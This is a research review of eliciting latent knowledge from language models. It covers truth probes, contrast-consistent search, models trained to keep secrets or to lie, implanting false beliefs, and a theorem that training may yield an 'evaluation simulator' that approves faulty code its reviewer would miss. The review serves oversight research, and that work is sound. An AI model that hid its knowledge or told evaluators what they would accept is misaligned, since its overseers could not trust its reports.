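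Mallen and colleagues criticise Redwood's datasets because the datasets don't "finetune any ground truth knowledge into the models". In their view, this makes the tasks a poorer analogy for overseeing a capable AI system, which does know the answers. A method may fail on Redwood's function dataset because the model never knew which programs were correct.

Redwood's team partly checked this by training probes on the true labels to see how well the activations could predict them. The probes did well on the diamond and story datasets, so the models did contain usable information. But the probes might have combined clues that the models themselves never combined, and the experiment with scrambled Python code gives some reason to suspect this.

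The quirky models remove much of this doubt but introduce a different ambiguity. A probe that succeeds in Bob's contexts may have found either the truth or what Alice would say. The two agree only because the researchers gave Alice correct labels. If Alice had learned from the annotators who listed 91 as prime, a probe trained on her answers could report that 91 is prime even in Bob's contexts. This would count as successful elicitation if the benchmark used the same labels as ground truth.

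The researchers acknowledge that they have no "robust philosophical definition of truth" to test against. They suggest that a representation of truth should agree with people's confident judgements, be useful to the model or for other tasks, and stay the same when someone rephrases a statement. They also concede that their training may have overwritten some of the model's natural workings, so truth might be harder to locate in a model without this training.

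Their experiments also don't cover a model that never tracks the truth but happens to give correct answers whenever people can check. The quirky models answer one way for Alice and another for Bob, and the probes are trained only on examples where the model has learned to answer truthfully. A predictor in the vault might have no such truthful mode for a probe to learn from.

### Models that keep a secret

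In October 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, introduced models that use a piece of information but deny having it. They describe the problem as discovering "knowledge that an LLM possesses but does not explicitly verbalize by default", which leaves open how to tell what a model possesses. They built three families:

- A Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
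- A side-constraint model follows a coded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in Polish, and won't reveal what the instruction is.
- A user-gender model gives advice suited to a man or to a woman, but claims not to know the user's gender.

Before testing elicitation methods, the researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets. They asked the Taboo model to give hints about a word of its choice, gave the side-constraint model new coded instructions, and asked the user-gender model questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The models did far better than untrained versions and about as well as versions that were given the secret in the prompt. This is a behavioural standard for knowledge, close to Flint's idea that knowledge shows in action, and another team can apply it without reading activations.

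The researchers then gave a smaller model, the auditor, the output of various elicitation methods and asked it to guess the secret. It had one guess for the word or the gender and five for the coded instruction. When the auditor could question the models directly, the best methods used only the models' input and output text. With these methods, it guessed correctly more than 90% of the time for the side-constraint and user-gender models. Tools that read the activations also helped with these two families, but less. Almost no method worked well on the Taboo models.

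In a separate test on ordinary conversations, the tools that read activations improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. When the researchers applied the same tools to models that had not been trained to keep a secret, the output didn't help, except slightly with coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. This control shows that the useful clues came from training the models to keep a secret, not from the tools or the questions.

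The researchers think the tools did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. In their view, the activations during a refusal often contain little trace of the secret word, even though the model has passed the behavioural test for knowing it. A probe that finds nothing during a refusal therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

The training recipe also affected the results. In an earlier draft, the Taboo and user-gender models were trained on small datasets devoted almost entirely to the secret. This biased their activations towards it and made the tools that read activations "unrealistically effective" on the Taboo models. The team later added at least ten times as many unrelated conversations, a change that could be made without altering the secrets or the behavioural test.

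The models are still simple. People can sometimes guess a Taboo word from the hints, and the researchers admit that a longer conversation might uncover the secrets without any special method. Each secret also comes from a single round of training, whereas one that emerged during a company's much longer training might be spread more widely through the network. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) proposes three conditions for such test models. They should withhold only what an overseer couldn't find out alone (selectivity), continue to withhold it when people try to elicit it (robustness), and still have the knowledge (retention).

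### The quirky benchmark in a later paper

A paper can keep a benchmark's name while describing a different recipe. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for a new elicitation method on three benchmarks, including one it calls "Quirky LM" and attributes to Mallen and colleagues. Its description of that benchmark differs from the original in almost every respect.

| | Mallen and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
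|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12 datasets, including arithmetic and reviews | 1,200 factual questions |
| When the model answers wrongly | When the prompt contains "Bob" | No condition mentioned |
| Base models | Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral | Llama 3, in two sizes |
| Score | AUROC and performance gap recovered | Percentage of correct answers |

Park and colleagues may have built new quirky models, since the original set includes none based on Llama 3. But they don't describe how they trained the models or where the 1,200 questions came from. Without Alice's contexts, they also have no direct check that a model has latent knowledge of the right answer when it gets a question wrong.

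The algorithm in *MechELK* also departs from the original design by taking the correct answer to each question as an input. In the hardest test by Mallen and colleagues, a probe could use correct answers only for Alice's easy questions. The *MechELK* algorithm looks for changes to the activations that make the correct answer more likely, so as written it requires the information that an elicitation method is supposed to find.

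The paper has other signs of carelessness. It credits Mallen and colleagues with inventing contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, and with formally introducing ELK, which the Alignment Research Center had posed in 2021. It reports an average of 78.5% for contrast-consistent search, but the six results in its main table average 74.0%.

*MechELK* includes a mathematical definition of latent knowledge, which the original paper lacks. But that definition doesn't specify which questions to ask or which models to train, so it can't replace the missing recipe. The paper's best score on Quirky LM, 87.4%, isn't comparable to the original 75%, which is a share of a gap between AUROCs. A fair comparison would require running the new method on the models that Mallen and colleagues released, with correct answers only for Alice's easy questions.

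## Formal criteria for what a language model knows

Mallen and colleagues trained their quirky models to know the right answers, so they did not need an exact condition for knowing something. Other researchers have proposed such conditions. In 2022, one group required a probe's outputs to obey a law of probability. In 2025, another defined knowledge by how often a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

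### The loss of contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for answering yes-or-no questions from a model's activations without labels or the model's own answers. They reasoned that if a model represents truth, the representation should be consistent under negation. For example, if a statement has a probability of 0.9, its negation should have a probability of 0.1. They expected few other features inside a model to have this property.

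To apply it, researchers turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both versions. All the Yes versions share a last word, which has nothing to do with truth. To remove its effect, the researchers subtract the average activations of the Yes versions from each one, and treat the No versions in the same way. A probe then converts the activations for each version into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that this version is true. For each pair, the loss is

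(p(Yes) + p(No) − 1)² + min(p(Yes), p(No))²

and training adjusts the probe to make the average loss as small as possible.

The part before the plus sign is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A useless probe that gives 0.5 to every statement would also achieve this. The part after the plus sign, the confidence loss, penalises such a probe. It is small only if one of the two probabilities is close to zero, and it is 0.25 when both are 0.5. If a probe gives 0.9 to Yes and 0.2 to No, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. To get a final answer, the researchers average p(Yes) and 1 − p(No), which gives 0.85 here, and answer "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

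The loss stays the same if we swap p(Yes) and p(No), so it can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe with each end treated as "true" and reported the higher accuracy.

They tested six models on ten datasets. Across the five models that had not been trained on most of the datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one of the two options, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to encourage further mistakes. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so in this case, at least, the probe had found something other than the answer the model would give.

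### Other features that satisfy the condition

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google, 2023) proved that a probe can satisfy the condition without tracking knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the letter z, a probe could give 1 to the Yes version and 0 to the No version of every question with the property, and do the reverse for every question without it. The two numbers always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

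Suppose we have just two statements, "97 is prime" (true) and "91 is prime" (false). One probe tracks the truth, and another tracks what hurried annotators would say.

| Statement | Probe for truth | Probe for the annotators' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 97 is prime | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 97 is not prime | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 91 is prime | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 91 is not prime | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In both columns, the probabilities of each statement and its negation add up to one, and the smaller is 0.01. The loss is 0.0001 per pair for both probes, even though one of them is wrong about 91. Subtracting the averages would remove a feature that gives "yes" for every number. But on a longer list the annotators would also reject some numbers, so the subtraction would not remove their opinion.

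Farquhar and colleagues extended the result to imperfect probes. We can change a probe's answer to one question by replacing each of its two probabilities p with 1 − p. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and both pairs have sums that differ from one by 0.1. The confidence loss also stays the same if we use a corrected version that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. By doing this for the questions we choose, we can make any probe give any set of answers without changing its loss.

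These proofs show that misleading probes exist, but not that training would find them. A simple probe may also be unable to express most arbitrary properties. The team therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the added word instead of the sentiment. Two standard methods for finding the main pattern in unlabelled data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, had done the same.

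In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned an expert called Alice (unrelated to the Alice of the quirky models) and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. The probes then predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, which would not be knowledge of the review either.

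In a third experiment, the prompt included examples in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt left out her answer to the last question. Nearly half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still gave the wrong answer she would have given about a company. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

Probes trained with labels did well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the right answers. The CCS loss, however, did not favour them.

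Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what many people and groups believe. Further laws of logic might rule out the bananas, but a person with coherent opinions would satisfy those laws too. In the vault example, a person's beliefs about the diamond can be perfectly consistent even when the diamond is gone, so these laws would not rule out the human simulator.

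### What later work found in the loss

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), Schouten and Bloem tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately on five datasets where CCS works well. Probes trained with only the confidence loss had average accuracies of 81% to 100%, compared with 60% to 70% for probes trained with only the consistency loss. So the consistency condition, which gave the method its name, contributed little to its accuracy on these datasets.

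Their explanation is that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. In well-built contrast pairs, truth is often one of the main things that vary. By contrast, a probe can be consistent simply because the activations hardly vary in its direction, which leaves every probability near 0.5. This also helps to explain the banana result, since a random word added to every prompt can easily become the largest source of variation.

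Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary, and solving for the best direction exactly. The exact solution doesn't depend on random starting values, which can have a large effect on results. When CCS used the activations at the answer word, its accuracy on SNLI averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. On data from the Recognising Textual Entailment challenges, it averaged only 54%. But the relative version doesn't solve the problem of other people's beliefs, because Alice's opinion about a review also reverses cleanly between the two versions of a pair.

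More recent results are worse for CCS. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS usually beats chance when the context is empty, but usually does worse than chance on questions relevant to a long conversation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares CCS with a newer method that also uses no human labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the newer method was 90.9% accurate and CCS was 63.0% accurate.

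Some researchers still build on CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) interprets the probe's output as "the model's internal estimate of the truth". Farquhar's proofs show that a low loss alone does not justify this interpretation.

### Knowledge as ranking correct answers higher

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave a definition that does refer to correct answers. It starts from a scoring method, which is any way of using a model to give a number to each possible answer to a question. We then list every pair made up of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that scoring method, is

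K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

averaged over all the ways of wording the question. A tie doesn't count as a success. If K is 1, the model has full knowledge of the fact by that method.

A score is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to output text, and internal if it can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by enough to rule out chance.

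Suppose we ask what the capital of Australia is, and we have two correct answers and three incorrect ones. These numbers are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Internal score | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Sydney | No | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Perth | No | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The two correct and three wrong answers form six pairs. The internal score ranks "Canberra" above all three wrong answers and "The city of Canberra" above Melbourne and Perth, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. Output probability ranks "Canberra" above Melbourne and Perth and "The city of Canberra" above only Perth, so K is 3/6, or 0.50. If no other external score did better, the difference would be 33 percentage points. Gekhman and colleagues report relative gaps, and here the relative gap would be 67%, because 5/6 is 67%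 higher than 3/6.

They applied the definition to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. They used about 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. They used another language model to label each answer as right or wrong. The internal score came from a probe trained on other questions. The external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would output "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

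The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct one a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one.

The definition of full knowledge (K = 1) only requires correct answers to score higher than incorrect ones, so a model can meet it even when the probe rates every answer as more likely wrong than right. In one published example, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so K was 1. But its score is meant to be the probability that an answer is correct, and it gave only 0.465 to "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 to "Volvo".

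The definition also covers all wordings of a question, all plausible answers and all external scores, whereas the researchers used one wording, a sample of answers and three external scores. To replicate the experiment, a second team would need their sampling settings and judge as well as the formula.

### How much of the gap is hidden

Establishing hidden knowledge requires an internal score that beats every external score, including any that nobody has tried yet. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* how much can depend on the choice of external score. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the model answered "YES" every time.

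A probe trained on the model's activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.89 without any training. The "YES" score was always higher, but usually by a larger margin for valid conclusions, so moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a version of the model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only about 0.01.

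A badly placed cut-off can't by itself explain Gekhman's 40%, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves their order unchanged, and K depends only on the order. But Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own answers, a classifier that saw only ten features of the answer's text predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the activations. Gekhman's external scores did not include a trained classifier of this kind. The probe learned from about 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores had no training, so part of the probe's advantage may come from the labels.

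*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes another useful control. The researchers train two probes to predict whether a model's answers are correct, one on that model's own activations and the other on a different model's. If the second probe does just as well, the signal could be something any model would pick up from the question and answer.

### Four standards for a representation of belief

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what a pattern in a model's activations would have to be like for us to gain anything by calling it a belief. They propose four standards:

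- **Accuracy:** the beliefs we read from the pattern are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** they roughly obey logic and probability, cover combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when we reword a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading them works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the pattern to decide what to output.

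Each standard is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't think any one of them is enough. They had previously tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained for accuracy on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone also fails, as already seen with CCS, because a property such as "most Westerners believe this" could satisfy it almost as well as truth.

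| Standard | Contrast-consistent search | Pair ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The loss ignores it, and results vary widely | K measures it directly |
| Coherence | The loss covers negation only | The definition covers rewording, but the study used one wording per question and no negations |
| Uniformity | Some probes work across tasks, but many fail in long conversations | The definition doesn't require it, and the study covers four kinds of fact |
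| Use | The loss ignores it | The definition ignores it |

Pair ranking does better on accuracy, but this makes it unsuitable for detecting false beliefs. K will be low for a model that firmly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, just as it would be for a model with no belief about the capital. Gekhman and colleagues also acknowledge that they left out related facts. For example, a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France might not know that Paris is in France.

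Neither criterion requires the model to use the representation, which researchers can test by changing the activations. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. The test is harder to interpret in practice, because *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* found that the same kind of intervention can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

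This standard creates a problem for the most striking cases of hidden knowledge. If a model never gives an answer in 1,000 attempts, the information behind the probe's high ranking of that answer has no visible effect on what the model says. The information may be present without guiding anything. The model might use it in other tasks, but a ranking can't show this. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) starts from the model's responses instead, and tests whether a single number representing the model's belief about a case can predict its responses to many different prompts about that case.

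The four standards define a systematised concept but set no cut-offs, so two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model has a belief. Requiring perfect coherence would make the decision easy but would probably exclude every current model. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence of the kind it tested, and recommends measuring how far models depart from the formal theory.

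### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers who teach a model a false claim know what the model would say if it fully accepted that claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this to measure how deeply a model holds a belief. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible reports of recent events, while others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

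They compared three methods. One put the false fact in the prompt, and another edited the parts of the network thought to store the original fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The framework tests for three signs of a deep belief. Generality means the model applies the fact in tasks that don't mention it. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven. Robustness means the model keeps the belief when someone argues against it or tells the model to reason from first principles. The third sign is that the model's activations for the false fact resemble those for true statements.

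Editing the network did badly throughout. Prompting and document training both passed the tests of generality, except on some of the absurd facts. An ordinary truth probe also classified most facts implanted by either method as true. But prompted models often abandoned the facts under pressure, while models trained on documents usually defended them. A probe could therefore classify a fact as true even if the model would abandon it after a few turns of argument. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two approaches by training models to accept facts listed in the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs still couldn't withstand several turns of push-back.

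Robustness is an addition to the standards of Herrmann and Levinstein, who discuss whether beliefs should stay stable over time but leave the question open. The tests also reveal beliefs that don't fit a yes-or-no definition. For example, the model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, trained probes to tell true from false, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Even when a probe flags a fact as false, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents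 contained unusually many words expressing surprise and the probe may have responded to those words.

Robustness is also an imperfect criterion, because a model trained to lie consistently would defend a false claim under pressure too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) studied 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and verified their beliefs by reading their written reasoning and checking that the same beliefs appeared in new tasks. Lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification had favoured models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

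## A formal statement of the elicitation problem

Pair ranking and truth probes assess a model after training, while the elicitation problem posed in 2021 concerns the training itself. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) defines the problem exactly and proves that a broad class of training methods can't be guaranteed to solve it.

### A weather reporter as a causal diagram

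The definitions rely on causal influence diagrams, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Agent Incentives*, used to work out which changes in an environment affect an agent's best decision. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net in which some variables stand for an agent's choices and goals. Friedl and colleagues introduce the idea with a weather reporter. A simple diagram for a weather reporter could have three kinds of variable:

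- Chance variables describe the world. Here they are the weather, Y, which can be sun, rain or fog, and the instrument readings, X, which depend on it.
- The decision variable, D, is the report. An arrow runs from X to D because the reporter sees the readings.
- The utility variable, U, is the reporter's reward, which depends on the weather and the report.

Every chance and utility variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the variables that point to it. The decision variable has no such table until the agent supplies one, called the agent's policy.

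Suppose today's readings make sun 60% likely and rain and fog 20% likely each, and the reporter gets a reward of 1 for naming the actual weather and 0 otherwise. Reporting sun then has an expected reward of 0.6, and reporting rain or fog has 0.2, so the optimal policy is to report sun. The environment shifts if, for example, the reporter moves to a foggier town, which changes the table for Y, or a sensor breaks, which changes the table for X.

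### Definitions of honesty and of a solution

Friedl and colleagues use such diagrams to define the main terms of the problem:

- A variable is **observable** if the developers can see its value and **latent** if they can't. For developers in a windowless office, the report is observable and the weather is latent.
- An **agent** is a rule that gives a policy for each shift. It is **robustly capable** on a set of shifts if its policy is optimal under every one of them.
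- A **training strategy** consists of an objective that depends only on observable variables, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent.
- An answer about Y is **truthful** if Y really has the stated value.
- An answer is **honest** if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, according to its own causal model and what it observes.

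A solution to ELK is a training strategy that produces a robustly capable agent and makes it answer questions honestly, including questions about variables that are latent for the developers.

Two football referees illustrate the difference between honesty and truth. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, his call is honest but false because he lacked the correct information. The second has linesmen who are never wrong, but he thinks someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest, because he reports what he believes, but he misread the correct information he had.

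Under this definition, the weather reporter is honest to say "It's sunny" without mentioning the 40% chance that it isn't. Similarly, an agent that is 51% sure the diamond is in the vault is honest if it says only that the diamond is there, though the vault's owner would probably prefer to be told the probability. Friedl and colleagues chose to define honesty by best guesses because language models usually make plain assertions. They acknowledge that a question could instead ask for a probability, which would require a different definition.

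### When the honest answer is also the true one

Honesty and truthfulness coincide under two main conditions. First, the agent must be in a position to guess correctly, which means its observations settle the answer with probability 1. The referee whose linesmen are 99% accurate doesn't meet this condition.

Second, the agent must be capable enough. This part of the argument uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, two of the paper's authors, which shows that an agent that does almost as well as possible under every shift must have an almost accurate causal model. An agent's regret, δ, is the expected reward it loses by comparison with the optimal policy. If its regret is at most δ under every shift, the probability it gives to the true value is at least

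1 − Cδ

where C is a constant that depends on the environment. If Cδ is below one half, the agent considers the true value more likely than all the others together, so its best guess is correct. For example, with C = 10 and δ = 0.03, the agent gives the true value a probability of at least 0.7. With δ = 0.06 the guarantee drops to 0.4, and the agent might favour a false value.

Developers can get honesty by rewarding truth if they have an infallible check on the latent variable, but they rarely do. With such a check, the incentive works even if the referee's linesmen are imperfect. If he is rewarded for every call that an infallible video check confirms, his best policy is to report what he thinks most likely.

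### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues study fallible checks by adding an evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator sees some of the variables and decides what the right answer was. The agent receives 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives whatever answer it expects the evaluator to accept. The human simulator in the 2021 report is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

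The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some under some other shift. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, the algorithm could return any of them. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

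The paper's example of code review makes the proof easier to follow. An agent judges whether programs are correct, and an engineer checks its answers. The training programs are simple enough that the engineer is always right, but later programs contain subtle faults that the engineer misses. The proof has five steps:

1. Define two goals for the agent. One gives a point for every true answer, and the other gives a point for every answer that matches the engineer's verdict.
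2. In training, the engineer's verdict is always true, so the two goals reward exactly the same answers. A policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other.
3. Consider an agent that has an accurate model of the world and pursues the second goal under every shift. By step 2, it is robustly capable in training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, so it may return this one.
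5. When a program has a fault that the engineer will miss, this agent says that the program is correct. Its model is accurate, so it doesn't believe its own answer, which makes the answer dishonest as well as wrong.

Suppose there are 100 training programs and 100 later ones, and that the engineer misses faults in 30 of the later ones.

| Agent | Reward in training | Later answers that are true | Later answers that match the engineer |
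|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Evaluation simulator | 100 | 70 | 100 |

The developers can't see the middle column of results. The first column doesn't distinguish the agents, and the last one favours the simulator.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, if annotators reliably list 91 as prime, an agent gets the most reward by agreeing. If an annotator gets a random 10% of numbers wrong, the agent can't predict which ones, and the correct answer is still rewarded 90% of the time.

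### What the formal account settles

The definitions settle several points that the 2021 report had left unclear or described only by example:

- **Whose latent variables are meant.** A latent variable is one the developers can't observe. The evaluator need not be the developers and may see different variables. The agent's beliefs are usually hidden from the developers too.
- **How honesty differs from truth.** Christiano and colleagues noticed that an honest reporter would lose marks if a human operator's trick fooled the AI system as well. They didn't define honesty in a way that separates a mistaken belief from a false report.
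- **Which mistakes favour a simulator.** In the 2021 report, any human mistake gives the human simulator an advantage. In the formal account, only learnable mistakes make the simulator's answers the best-rewarded ones.
- **What the agent might simulate.** The evaluator can be any mechanism that rewards answers, so a set of software tests counts as well as a person.
- **What kind of failure it is.** The agent remains capable after the shift but pursues the wrong goal, so its false answers are not a failure of ability.

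The definitions leave out one central difficulty, matching the predictor's variables to human concepts, which Christiano and colleagues considered a crucial part of ELK. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the true environment have the same variables, and that developers and agent share a language for asking about them. They acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be about something absent from the agent's model.

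The definition of divergent goals is also imprecise, because it requires that pursuing the wrong goal be "very suboptimal" by the standard of the right one but doesn't specify how large the loss must be. The evaluation simulator above gives 70 true answers out of a possible 100, and readers could disagree about whether that shortfall is large enough.

### What the proof adds to the 2021 counterexample

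The 2021 report already contained the proof's main step, which is that both kinds of agent do equally well in training if the evaluator makes no mistakes. But the report's counterexamples defeated one training method at a time, whereas the theorem covers every strategy that meets its conditions. In the formal version, the agent and evaluator also share all their variables, which shows that the risk doesn't depend on a difficult translation between the AI system's concepts and ours.

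Much of this generality comes from the assumption of indifference. If a strategy may return any agent that is optimal in training, the proof only has to show that one of those agents is dishonest. The paper's abstract describes the result as covering feedback-based strategies that depend "only on agent behaviour" and does not mention indifference, although the conclusion does. The two conditions are not equivalent, because an algorithm that receives feedback only on behaviour might still tend to return simple agents, and developers might know this.

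The informal work also examined strategies that favour one reporter over another. Alignment Research Center considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator's answers don't distinguish a safe diamond from a faked video. The counterexample was a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers, picks a possible world that fits the video, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary, but they don't reveal what the predictor knows. The theorem doesn't cover strategies that use this reward, because they are not indifferent.

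### How much depends on the assumptions

Treating an agent's beliefs as a causal model barely weakens the impossibility result, because the result requires only one possible dishonest agent. Christiano and colleagues defended their use of Bayes nets similarly. They expected real AI systems to reason more messily, but thought it would be strange if a method worked on those systems and failed on one that reasons with a Bayes net.

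The assumption matters more for the definition of honesty, because deciding whether a language model's answer is honest requires knowing which value its causal model makes most probable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* found little exact coherence, so current models may not have a single set of probabilities.

No real system is close to optimal under every possible shift. The impossibility theorem doesn't require this of every agent, since its proof can use one with an accurate model. The result on when honesty and truthfulness coincide does require near-optimality under every shift, and it also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except its own reward. A weather report doesn't change the weather, but a confident report that a bank is about to fail could cause a run on it.

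The proof of the theorem on learnable mistakes has a gap. The theorem assumes only that an agent is optimal in training, but the proof uses a result for agents that are nearly optimal under every shift to conclude that the agent has accurate beliefs. An agent that is optimal only in training might have come to share the evaluator's mistake. If it believed that 91 was prime, it would be giving a false answer honestly.

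Requiring exact optimality also means that one predictable mistake in training is enough to rule out an honest agent. Christiano and colleagues argued that a method that favours the honest reporter when the data are perfect should still find it when there are a few errors. For instance, a method that needs only 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also suggested penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, and looking for the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter so that people could check or discard them.

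The most demanding assumption is that a strategy must produce an honest agent with certainty. A strategy that does so in 999 runs out of 1,000 fails, just like one that never does. This standard suits the Alignment Research Center's aim of studying worst cases, which it acknowledged "may or may not come up in practice". A company deciding whether to use a model would want to know how likely dishonesty is, and the theorem doesn't provide a probability.

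### Methods that inspect a model's internals

The theorem applies even to a reporter that reads a model's activations, as the one in the vault does, if its trainers reward it only for its answers. An evaluation simulator can then earn just as much reward. To avoid the theorem, a strategy must make the feedback depend on the model's internals or restrict which reporters training can find. Using a simple probe restricts the reporters, because such a probe can express only some of the possible rules for answering.

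Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on feedback based on interpretability methods, which try to work out what happens inside a model. The Alignment Research Center's earlier *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes a related idea, a hoped-for method of estimation that might distinguish two reasons for the same prediction, which feedback on the prediction alone can't do. For example, a model might predict that a smiling face will appear on camera because a smiling person will be in the room, or because someone will tamper with the camera.

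The method depends on explaining why a model's behaviour follows a pattern, such as a diamond remaining present from one moment to the next. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for something weaker than a proof, but says that the group did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". The theorem therefore does not rule out this method, but it gives no reason to expect the method to succeed.

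### How trained models usually generalise

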